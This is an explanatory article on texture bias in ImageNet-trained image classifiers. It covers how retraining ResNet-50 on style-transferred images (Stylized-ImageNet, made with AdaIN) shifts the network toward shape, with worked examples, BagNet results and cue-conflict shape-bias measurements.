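# Retraining vision networks on style-transferred images to shift them from texture to shape

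## Texture bias and why researchers retrain networks on altered images

Texture bias is an image classifier's tendency to label objects by surface pattern rather than shape. When shown a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, people answer "cat", while a standard classifier trained on photographs tends to answer "elephant". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) documented this tendency in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, then retrained the same kind of network on a version of its training set in which the styles of random paintings replaced the original textures. The retrained network mostly classified images by shape. Measuring this change in behaviour is easier than finding out what changed inside the network to produce it, which requires some knowledge of how such networks operate.

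### From pixels to a label

The networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which receive a photograph as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A CNN processes the grid with filters, which are small blocks of learned numbers called weights, often covering only 3 by 3 positions. At each position as a filter moves across the grid, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The results form a map, called a channel, or "unit" for short, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture and how strongly.

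A layer holds many filters and so produces many channels. The next layer's filters run over those channels instead of the raw pixels, so they can respond to combinations of features, such as an edge beside a patch of brown. The part of the picture that can influence a value is called that value's receptive field, and it grows with depth. It is 3 pixels across in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Many networks add pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, and the receptive field grows faster after each one.

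ResNet-50, the 50-layer CNN used in most of the experiments, ends by averaging each of its 2,048 final channels over the whole picture. For each class, such as "tabby cat", a linear classifier then multiplies each average by a weight for that class and adds up the products. The network's answer is the class with the highest total. During training, an algorithm feeds the network labelled pictures in batches and adjusts every weight, including those in the filters, slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

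The labelled pictures usually come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, Ballester and Araujo (2016) count 118 dog classes, 60 bird classes and one horse class. Two dog breeds can have nearly the same body and differ mostly in coat, so sorting them may force a network to rely on fur. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) considered this as a possible source of texture bias in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Researchers report ImageNet accuracy as top-1, the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is right, and top-5, the share for which the right class is among its first five choices.

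### What counts as texture and what counts as shape

Geirhos and colleagues defined texture and shape explicitly because both words are used loosely in everyday speech. A texture is an image region whose statistics are stationary, meaning that they stay the same from place to place. In fur or brickwork, for example, a sample from the left of the region has the same mix of colours, edges and spacings as a sample from the right. A silhouette is the outer contour of an object. Shape means all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the line where a cat's foreleg crosses its chest.

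A texture can contain small shapes, so the boundary between texture and shape depends on scale. One bottle is a shape, but a photograph packed edge to edge with bottles is a texture, because every part of it resembles every other part. Geirhos and colleagues used such photographs as textures for man-made objects, which often have no distinctive surface.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already turned the idea into a calculation. Take one layer of a trained CNN and write F<sub>ik</sub> for the response of channel i at position k. For every pair of channels, multiply their responses position by position and add up the products:

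G<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> F<sub>ik</sub> F<sub>jk</sub>

The resulting table, the Gram matrix, records which patterns tend to occur together, but not where, because the sum runs over all positions. To generate a new texture, an algorithm starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image's Gram matrices match those of a source picture. A photograph of gravel produces more gravel, while a photograph of an object produces a scrambled image that preserves small neighbourhoods but not the overall arrangement.

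### Two accounts of how CNNs recognise objects

The older account, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, follows naturally from the layered design. Early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers combine the parts into a car. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that high-level units "appear to learn representations of shapes occurring in natural images", and a well-known review of deep learning from the same year described the later layers similarly. Several findings supported this account. Visualisations of late channels often highlighted object parts, and one set of experiments found that CNNs, like children, preferred shape over colour when the two disagreed. CNNs were also the best available predictors of activity in the brain regions primates use to recognise objects, and shape is the most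 important cue people use for that task.

The rival account, the texture hypothesis, is that CNNs rely more on local texture than on global shape. Its early support came from three kinds of experiment, none of which is conclusive alone.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) scrambled ImageNet pictures with the Gram-matrix texture-synthesis procedure and tested VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer CNN, on the results. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures are very hard for people to identify. The test somewhat favors VGG-16, because the procedure preserves the same statistics that a network of the VGG family computes. The procedure also fails for newer architectures such as ResNet, and Brendel and Bethge suggest that this may be because deeper networks depend more on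 how distant parts of a picture relate.

Gatys and colleagues also found that a linear classifier given only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the complete network. But the filter sizes imply that each value in that layer has a receptive field of 268 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel image, so each channel could respond to a whole object before the Gram matrix discarded the positions of those responses. The experiment therefore shows that accurate classification doesn't require the final layout of responses, which is a weaker claim than that texture alone is enough.

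Ballester and Araujo removed texture and kept shape by giving line drawings to AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two CNNs trained on ImageNet photographs. They used 80 sketches in each of nine categories, from a collection that people label correctly about 73% of the time. "Safety pin" was among AlexNet's ten most probable answers for 79 of the 80 aeroplanes, and "hook, claw" was among GoogLeNet's for all 80. AlexNet ranked the correct label for the horses about 724th out of 1,000 on average, which is worse than a random ordering would do. The networks did better on birds and dogs, but those categories also included many more ImageNet classes.

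Thin lines on white paper do look more like a safety pin than like a photograph of a horse, which weakens the experiment. CNNs often fail on any kind of picture unlike those in their training set, so failure on sketches need not mean that they lack a representation of shape. Ballester and Araujo note that a CNN trained on sketches can classify them, and cite one that beat the human score. Geirhos and colleagues had the same problem with black silhouettes and edge drawings. Networks did much worse than people on both, but they identified the shift away from natural photographs as a confound, so they then used pictures in which texture and shape indicate different classes.

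The strongest early evidence came from a network that cannot use global shape. Brendel and Bethge took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines channels at a single position and does not widen the receptive field, so even the last layer responds only to small patches. The resulting BagNets come in versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for every class. The network then averages the evidence over all patches, so the result does not depend on where the patches lie relative to one another. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture of five loose wheels, which would yield more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

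A BagNet using 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture's area, reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, roughly the level of AlexNet, whose 2012 results brought CNNs into general use. Geirhos and colleagues reported 70.0% for the 9-pixel version and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of ImageNet can therefore be solved without any information about how the parts of an object fit together.

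BagNets use local features, but these are not always textures in the strict sense. When Brendel and Bethge looked up the image patches that carried the most evidence, they found flamingo beaks, lettering on book jackets and, for the tench, human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up this large fish for the camera. A beak is a small shape. Discussions of the texture hypothesis often blur this distinction between "local" and "textural", and a network that no longer relies on fur might still depend on beaks.

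The other qualification is that a BagNet shows what would suffice, and an ordinary CNN may do something else. Brendel and Bethge tested this by greying out patches spaced across a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate losses of evidence add up exactly to the joint loss if the patches are far enough apart, because each contributes independently. VGG-16 behaved almost the same way for image parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated more from this pattern, so they do combine distant parts to some extent. Still, the patches that mattered to BagNets also mattered to deeper networks. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNets ranked highest, ResNet-50's average confidence in its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. Masking squares chosen by standard methods with full access to ResNet-50 lowered it to 0.38 at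 best.

### Keeping the network and changing its surroundings

If local cues suffice for ImageNet, texture bias could come from the training pictures. It could also come from the architecture, since small filters sliding over a picture might be better suited to fur than to outlines. Testing already trained networks cannot separate these explanations, so researchers retrain the same architecture with the same procedure, change one property of the data, and compare the resulting networks. If a trait changes, it depends on the data, at least for that architecture; otherwise, it must come from the architecture, the training procedure, or some property of the pictures that the alteration left intact.

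Hermann and colleagues compared how well networks learn shape and texture, using figures devised by the psychologist David Navon in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. The large letter serves as shape and the small one as texture, so the two differ only in scale. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the same figures, once with the large letter as the correct answer and once with the small one. Both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples. The architectures therefore do not prevent the networks from learning shape. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on restyled photographs and similarly concluded that the texture bias of ImageNet-trained networks is "not by design but induced by" the training data.

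Ideally, the altered images would differ from the originals only in texture, but it is seldom possible to change just one property of a picture. Applying a painting's style also changes colours and contrast, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that their altered set contains too much fine, high-frequency detail. Until further experiments separate these effects, any difference between the networks can be attributed only to the changes as a whole.

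Biologists have used the same design on animals for half a century. In a normal cat, each neuron in the visual cortex responds to lines and edges near a preferred angle, and together the neurons cover all angles. Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, asked whether that coverage depends on what a young animal sees. They raised two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a cylinder with stripes at a single angle on its walls. Blakemore and Mitchell (1973), summarising the experiment in *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning*, reported that the kittens saw the stripes for almost 300 hours in their first five months. Afterwards none of the recorded neurons responded to lines at right angles to the stripes, and nearly all preferred angles within 45 degrees of them. The neurons for the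 missing angles might have died off or changed their preference. Blakemore and Mitchell favoured the second explanation, since they found no silent regions of cortex and no sign of degeneration.

*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) reviews studies of striped surroundings, which had mixed results. Some early studies found no effect. One optical-imaging study found about 60% more cortex devoted to the familiar angle, and another, with kittens in goggles, found a three- to sixfold excess. Hunt and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in method, age and duration of exposure, and perhaps to biased sampling of neurons in the early studies. They also note that some of the structure is there before an animal opens its eyes, so visual surroundings shift the balance of what is already present in the cortex.

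Researchers have also run the rearing experiment on learning algorithms. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues imitated the goggles by removing nearly everything from natural images except structure at one angle. They trained five learning algorithms on mixtures of natural and filtered patches, and in all five, the learned filters over-represented the goggle angle. These models were trained without class labels and were far smaller and simpler than ResNet-50, but the results show the kind of evidence a rearing experiment can give when the experimenter inspects the filters themselves.

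### Why new answers do not prove new machinery

Blakemore and Cooper examined neurons, whereas the main result of retraining on stylised images is that the share of answers that follow shape rose from 22% to 81%. This result doesn't show where in the network the change took place, because a change in the final classifier's weights can be enough to change an answer. In an invented example, one channel responds to elephant skin and another to the outline of a cat, and a picture with both cues gives them values of 1.0 and 0.8. If the classifier multiplies the skin channel by 2 for "elephant" and the outline channel by 1 for "cat", the elephant wins by 2.0 to 0.8. If those weights change to 0.5 and 2, the cat wins by 1.6 to 0.5, even though both filters are unchanged.

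Something like the first half of this example occurs in real networks. Hermann and colleagues could extract more information about shape from the later layers of an ImageNet-trained CNN than its classifications reflected. The network classified images by texture despite having this information. Retraining might therefore create new shape filters, or it might give more weight to ones the network had already learned from photographs. Either change would raise the share of shape answers.

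The training procedure makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks starting from ImageNet-trained weights gave better results than networks trained from scratch, and they used the pretrained networks throughout. Their ResNet-50 had therefore already learned a full set of filters from ordinary photographs before it was trained on stylised images. In the terms of the kitten experiments, it was more like a kitten that grew up in an ordinary house and was later moved into the striped cylinder than one raised among stripes.

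## How style transfer makes a training set without useful texture

Neural style transfer is a family of methods that redraw one picture in the style of another. Geirhos and colleagues used it to make Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph is restyled but keeps its label. A ring-tailed lemur keeps its outline and posture and stays in roughly the same place, but brushwork replaces its fur. The same brushwork could appear on a truck, so it gives almost no information about the label.

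### Style as a set of statistics

The Gram-matrix procedure for synthesising textures does not preserve the arrangement of a picture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, added a second target that holds the layout in place. The new picture must match a painting's Gram matrices in five layers of VGG-19, and it must also match a photograph's responses in one fairly deep layer, position by position. They chose a deep layer because the early ones fix a picture almost pixel for pixel, whereas the later ones fix the objects and their arrangement but leave the exact pixels open. As in texture synthesis, an algorithm adjusts random noise, here to reduce a total error:

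L = a · L<sub>content</sub> + b · L<sub>style</sub>

L<sub>content</sub> adds up the squared differences between the responses to the new picture and to the photograph. L<sub>style</sub> does the same for the Gram matrices of the new picture and the painting. The weights a, on content, and b, on style, set the balance. A large b produces a texture made from the painting that hardly shows the photograph's content, while a large a keeps the scene clear but matches the style poorly. Usually no picture satisfies both targets exactly, and Gatys and colleagues accept that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled".

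The method is slow because it runs a separate optimization for every picture. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds for a picture 256 pixels wide. At that rate, 1.3 million photographs would take one graphics processor about seven months. Their own method takes 0.027 seconds per picture, or about ten hours for the whole set.

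### AdaIN, with numbers for one channel

Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) replaces the Gram matrix with two numbers per channel, the mean and the standard deviation of its responses over all positions. The photograph and the painting both pass through the first few layers of VGG-19, whose weights stay fixed. AdaIN then adjusts each of the photograph's channels:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

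Here x is the photograph's map for one channel, y is the painting's map for the same channel, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. The formula replaces the photograph's mean and standard deviation with the painting's. A decoder, a second network that roughly mirrors the VGG-19 layers in reverse, then turns the adjusted channels back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, after which it could handle paintings outside the training set.

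A channel that responds to brushstrokes might give 1, 3, 3 and 9 at four positions in the photograph, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. At the same positions in the painting, it might give 11.5, 10.5, 10.5 and 7.5, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5. AdaIN subtracts 4 from the photograph's values and divides by 3, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. It then multiplies by 1.5 and adds 10, which gives 8.5, 9.5, 9.5 and 12.5. The channel now responds strongly everywhere, as it does to the painting, but its highest response is still at the fourth position, as in the photograph. The painting's weakest response was at that position, but its location had no effect because AdaIN uses only the painting's mean and standard deviation. When Huang and Belongie left out AdaIN and gave the decoder both sets of channels side by side, contours of objects from the style picture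 appeared in the output.

AdaIN transfers less of the painting's style than matching Gram matrices does. A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, G<sub>ii</sub>, equals the number of positions times (μ² + σ²) for channel i, so matching the mean and the spread also matches the diagonal. The other entries record which channels respond together, and AdaIN does not set those to the painting's values. It only shifts and scales each channel, which leaves the correlation between any two channels as it was in the photograph. Some of the photograph's texture statistics therefore remain after the AdaIN step, and whether a classifier can still use them has to be tested by experiment.

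A coefficient α controls the strength of the stylisation. The decoder receives (1 − α) times the photograph's original responses plus α times the AdaIN result. At α = 0 it approximately reproduces the photograph, and at α = 1 it applies the style in full. In the example, α = 0.5 gives responses of 4.75, 6.25, 6.25 and 10.75.

### The recipe for Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues took their styles from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings from the data-science competition site Kaggle. They discarded any painting smaller than 224 by 224 pixels, cut the largest possible square from each of the others and shrank it to that size. They stylised each photograph in ImageNet's training and validation sets once, using AdaIN with α = 1.0 and a randomly chosen painting. The same painting could be used for more than one photograph.

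On average, each painting supplied the style for about 16 photographs drawn from across the 1,000 classes, and the roughly 1,300 photographs in a single class received nearly as many different styles. A network therefore cannot learn to recognise a class, such as lemurs, by its brushwork. It could still memorise individual pictures, because it was trained on each photograph in the same style in all 60 epochs (passes through the training set).

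Geirhos and colleagues used the slower Gram-matrix method, rather than AdaIN, to make the test pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They wanted to rule out the possibility that a network had merely adapted to the quirks of AdaIN and would look shape-biased only on pictures made the same way. They needed just 1,280 test pictures, so speed hardly mattered. The two methods are not fully independent, since both represent style using features from VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet.

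### Whether local texture still suffices

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether stylisation had removed the useful texture by training BagNets, the ResNet-50 variants that see only small patches, on SIN. If small patches were still enough to solve the task, these networks would do well on SIN too. They trained each network for 60 epochs with the settings they had used for ResNet-50. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent on the validation images, and the number in a BagNet's name is its patch width in pixels.

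| Network | Trained on IN, tested on IN | Trained on SIN, tested on SIN | Trained on IN, tested on SIN | Trained on SIN, tested on IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 16.4 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 4.2 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |

Moving from photographs to stylised pictures lowers BagNet-9's accuracy by 60 points but ResNet-50's by only about 14. ResNet-50 beats a network that sees only 33-pixel patches by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 30.1 points on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). These results support Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that the new set pushes a network to combine information from distant parts of a picture.

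The stylized images still contain some local information that BagNets can use. Guessing would put the right class among the first five 0.5% of the time. Even BagNet-9 does so twenty times as often, and BagNet-33 does so for nearly half of the images. Some of this information may be texture that AdaIN lets through, but much of it is probably small shapes such as beaks and eyes, which fit in a 33-pixel patch. The BagNet test also cannot separate a loss of texture from damage to small shapes, because heavy brushwork over a beak would lower a BagNet's accuracy too.

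### Why the transfer runs mostly one way

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reaches only 16.4% top-5 accuracy on stylised pictures (SIN), but one trained on SIN reaches 82.6% on photographs, higher than its score on SIN. Geirhos and colleagues take this to mean that features learned on SIN generalise well. One plausible reason is that a photograph still contains everything the SIN-trained network relies on, with cleaner contours, whereas a stylised picture has lost what the ordinary network relies on. On top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure, however, the SIN-trained network scores 60.2% on photographs and the ordinary one 76.1%.

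Because the SIN-trained network started from ImageNet-trained weights, part of the 82.6% could be left over from that earlier training. BagNet-9 also started from ImageNet-trained weights, which scored 70.0% on photographs. After 60 epochs of training on SIN, where its earlier skill did not help, it scored 10.9% on photographs. So the 82.6% cannot be just left over from the ImageNet training, although the pretrained filters may well have made it easier to reach.

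The asymmetry also appears when researchers remove texture instead of replacing it. *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, a 2024 paper, smooths street photographs with an algorithm that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. Networks trained on the original photographs lost about 35 points when tested on the smoothed ones, while networks trained on the smoothed ones gained about 2 points when tested on the originals.

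### What stylisation leaves behind and what it adds

Style transfer also damages the contours in SIN images, because the decoder draws every outline in the painting's strokes, and a thin leg or a whisker can vanish into them. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, tried to limit this damage for one set of photographs by enlarging them to 1,440 pixels, stylising them and then shrinking them to 480. This works because the filters have a fixed size in pixels, so strokes cover a smaller part of an enlarged object.

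Style transfer also changes colour. In the Gram-matrix method, the painting supplies the colours as well as the brushwork. AdaIN does the same unless the user first matches the painting's colours to the photograph's, an option that Huang and Belongie describe but the SIN recipe does not include. Random colours make it even harder to tell a lemon from an orange, which are already hard to distinguish without texture, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*.

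Changes in colour may explain a good part of the benefit of stylising images with a small set of paintings, but not the whole benefit of using a large set. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They trained the networks on street scenes from a video game and tested them on photographs of real streets. Random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue did about as well as stylisation with 15 paintings. Stylisation with 10,000 paintings did clearly better than either.

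Paintings also add fine detail of their own, such as canvas grain and the edges of strokes. Blurring was the only kind of distortion on which the SIN-trained network did worse than the ordinary one, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it had come to rely on sharp edges, which blurring removes. Eisenhardt and colleagues observed that plain paintings give washed-out textures and busy ones can add artefacts, so they sorted the collection into low, medium and high complexity and trained a network on 10,000 paintings from each group. Complexity made no measurable difference at that number of styles, as the three networks scored 32.10, 32.17 and 32.21 on the real streets. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, on a scale to 100.

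### Newer ways to randomise texture

Researchers still regularly used AdaIN with paintings from the same Kaggle collection in 2025 and 2026, mostly changing how they applied it. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) object that SIN gives each photograph one permanent style. They stylise pictures during training, drawing from 1,000 paintings, so that a photograph can look different on each epoch. An epoch with stylisation and their other alterations took about 2.6 times as long as one of plain training. Hamscher and colleagues put several styles into one picture. They scatter random points over it, assign each pixel to the nearest point, and give each resulting cell the style of its own painting or leave some cells untouched. With up to half of 16 cells stylised, their segmentation networks did nearly as well on ordinary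 photographs as networks trained only on originals. Stylising every cell shifted the networks further towards shape but reduced accuracy more.

The source of the styles also varies. Li and colleagues took each style from another photograph in the training set, at α = 0.5. A chimpanzee might be given the surface of a lemon and labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Texture therefore still carries some information about the label, whereas SIN is designed to make texture uninformative, and the results differ accordingly. Their ResNet-50 reached 17.4% top-1 accuracy on SIN, against 7.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the SIN-trained one, but it kept its full accuracy on photographs. In the street-scene experiments of Eisenhardt and colleagues, styles from paintings worked better than styles from the game or from the real streets used for testing, which suggests that variety matters more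 than realism.

Other researchers use random styles instead of taking them from individual paintings. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, a 2024 paper on computer vision for spacecraft, adopts a method that feeds random style vectors to the transfer network. A style vector is the list of numbers by which the network represents a style, and a random one need not match any picture. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation*, also use random styles, but apply them only to parts of a picture because, they argue, stylising all of it can distort important structures. They sample candidate patches and stylise the one where brightness changes most sharply from pixel to pixel, along with a second patch chosen at random. On STL-10, a small set with ten classes, ResNet-50 reached 81.7% accuracy this way, against 79.2%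 with random patches only and 76.1% without stylisation. Ji and colleagues credit the gain to "more robust structural representations", but they measured accuracy, not reliance on shape. Brightness also changes sharply at outlines, so their selection rule may disturb shape as well as texture.

Siedel and colleagues applied AdaIN to pictures from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. They reasoned that such pictures have good shapes but slightly false textures, which a painting's style would cover up. Stylising every picture in an imitation of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, worsened the usual quality score from 2.5 to 52.0. This score compares the pictures' statistics with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Yet classifiers trained on partly stylised sets did better than those trained on unstylised ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100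 classes, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3%.

An image generator could also produce a chimpanzee with lemon skin without style transfer. In *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a similar approach against biases in general, not texture in particular. They find the training pictures on which a biased classifier errs most, have a captioning model describe them, and have a diffusion model generate more pictures that break the pattern that misled the classifier. However, pictures from text-to-image models can be unreliable training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a 2026 paper on this problem, lists distorted texture and structure among the likely causes.

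Diffusion models also led to a method that needs no second picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, a 2023 paper, reports training a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added random noise, the kind that diffusion models learn to remove. With the noise also added in testing, the share of shape answers rose from 21% to 78%, close to the 81% that SIN achieved. Noise hides fine detail, whereas stylisation replaces it with detail that doesn't help predict the label.

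## What the retrained networks do when shape and texture disagree

A network that scores well on stylised pictures can recognise objects without their usual textures, but its score does not show whether it follows shape or texture when the two conflict. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by giving networks and people the same cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

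### Making the cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category, such as elephant skin or a shop display full of clocks. They replaced any picture that was misclassified by at least one of four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). If a network could not recognise elephant skin by itself, its answer to a cat covered in elephant skin would be hard to interpret.

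The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, five for each of the 256 ways to pair a shape category with a texture category. In 16 of those pairings the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture. The 80 images from these pairings contain no conflict, so the researchers excluded them and analyzed the other 1,200.

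When shape and texture disagree, a network's answer can be very one-sided. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat, and a patch of elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant. For a combined picture of the cat with elephant skin, the network's top three classes were Indian elephant at 63.9%, indri (a kind of lemur) at 26.4% and black swan at 9.6%. That left only about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

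### Testing people on the same pictures

Ten people each judged all 1,280 pictures in a dark cabin, with their heads on a chin rest. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix their gaze, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 200. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the picture, but only 200 fits the trial length of 2,200 milliseconds in its appendix.) The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks pass each picture through their layers only once. A screen with 16 icons then appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the person clicked on one. The whole session took 47 minutes.

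The instructions did not mention shape or texture. People were asked to click on the category they saw, guessing if unsure, and were told that there was "no right or wrong answer". Each person first practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after every mistake, to learn where the icons were.

The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' answers to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For example, "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

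### Calculating shape bias

Each answer to a cue-conflict image can match the shape category, the texture category or neither. Shape bias uses only the answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches)

A shape bias above 50% means that a network chooses the shape category more often than the texture category. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on the same 1,200 images. It matched the shape category on 11.7% of the images (about 140) and the texture category on 48.4% (about 581). Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

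On the remaining 479 or so images, about 40% of the set, the network matched neither category, and these images do not count towards the score. Such losses are normal. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The Shape and Simplicity Biases of Adversarially Robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, scored six networks on the same set, and each network matched one of the two categories on between 669 and 877 images. A shape bias of 81% therefore means that a network chose the shape in 81% of the images where it matched either category, not in 81% of all the images.

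### Scores for people and for ordinary networks

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet photographs, did so far less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks, because an algorithm had combined randomly chosen pictures.

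The measured shape bias depends on which trained copy of a network is tested. Chen and colleagues, using copies from the PyTorch software library, measured 22.2% for ResNet-50, almost the same as in 2019, but 25.1% for GoogLeNet and only 26.4% for AlexNet. Hermann and colleagues trained their own AlexNet, which scored 28.2%. Geirhos and colleagues took their AlexNet from the collection for Caffe, another library, and it scored 42.9%, well above the other two AlexNets. All of these copies followed texture more often than shape.

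Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar bias in a 152-layer ResNet, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small. A 101-layer ResNet trained on Open Images, a different collection of labelled photographs, had qualitatively the same bias as one trained on ImageNet.

ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on SIN, and in many categories it came close to people's. Chen and colleagues measured 81.37% on the copy that Geirhos and colleagues released. AlexNet and VGG-16 also shifted towards shape when Geirhos and colleagues trained them on SIN.

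### Changing the instructions and the pictures

To check whether people chose shapes only because they took "the category you see" to mean the object's outline, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to two more groups of ten. The group told to ignore texture and click on the shape gave almost the same answers as the group given the neutral instruction. The group told to ignore shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias and was slower, with a median reaction time of 942 milliseconds against 828 for the neutral group. People therefore follow shape by default and find it difficult to stop, at least when a picture is visible for a fifth of a second.

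The result might also depend on style transfer, which produced both the training images and the test images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made a second kind of conflict image without it, by filling an object's black silhouette with a photograph of a texture. Rotating the 48 textures by ten angles gave them 480 fillings. Each of 32 people saw 160 of these images and never saw the same silhouette twice.

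People again favoured shape, and the SIN-trained ResNet-50 again gave more shape answers than the ordinary one, but the ordinary networks' texture bias was weaker than on the style-transfer images. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results much harder to interpret because the pictures don't clearly separate texture from shape. For example, a cat silhouette cut from a photograph of many bottles may contain several complete bottle shapes, and it lacks the cat's internal contours. The control is better evidence for the direction of the main result than for its size.

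### Starting from a network that already knew ImageNet

The main text describes the 81% network as a ResNet-50 trained on SIN, and only the appendix mentions that it started from ImageNet-trained weights. Geirhos and colleagues give no figures for the networks they trained from scratch, so it is unclear how shape-biased a ResNet-50 becomes when trained only on stylised images.

In *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, Brochu (2019) repeated the procedure on other pictures and wrote that Geirhos and colleagues had trained their ResNet from scratch. He listed his own use of pretrained networks as a difference between the two studies, although both had used them.

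Because the network was already pretrained, the scores of 22% and 81% describe the same network before and after 60 more epochs of training. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can reverse an existing texture bias. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, began at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after 20 epochs and again after 40. The starting rate was ten times the one Geirhos and colleagues later used for fine-tuning, so training could have changed the pretrained filters considerably.

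### Four ways to combine photographs and stylised pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50:

- The ordinary network, trained on ImageNet (IN) photographs only.
- The SIN-trained network, which continued from the ordinary one with 60 epochs on stylised pictures.
- The SIN+IN network, which also continued from the ordinary one, but with 45 epochs on both sets pooled into one of twice the size.
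- Shape-ResNet, which continued from the SIN+IN network with 60 epochs of fine-tuning on photographs alone, at a starting rate of 0.01.

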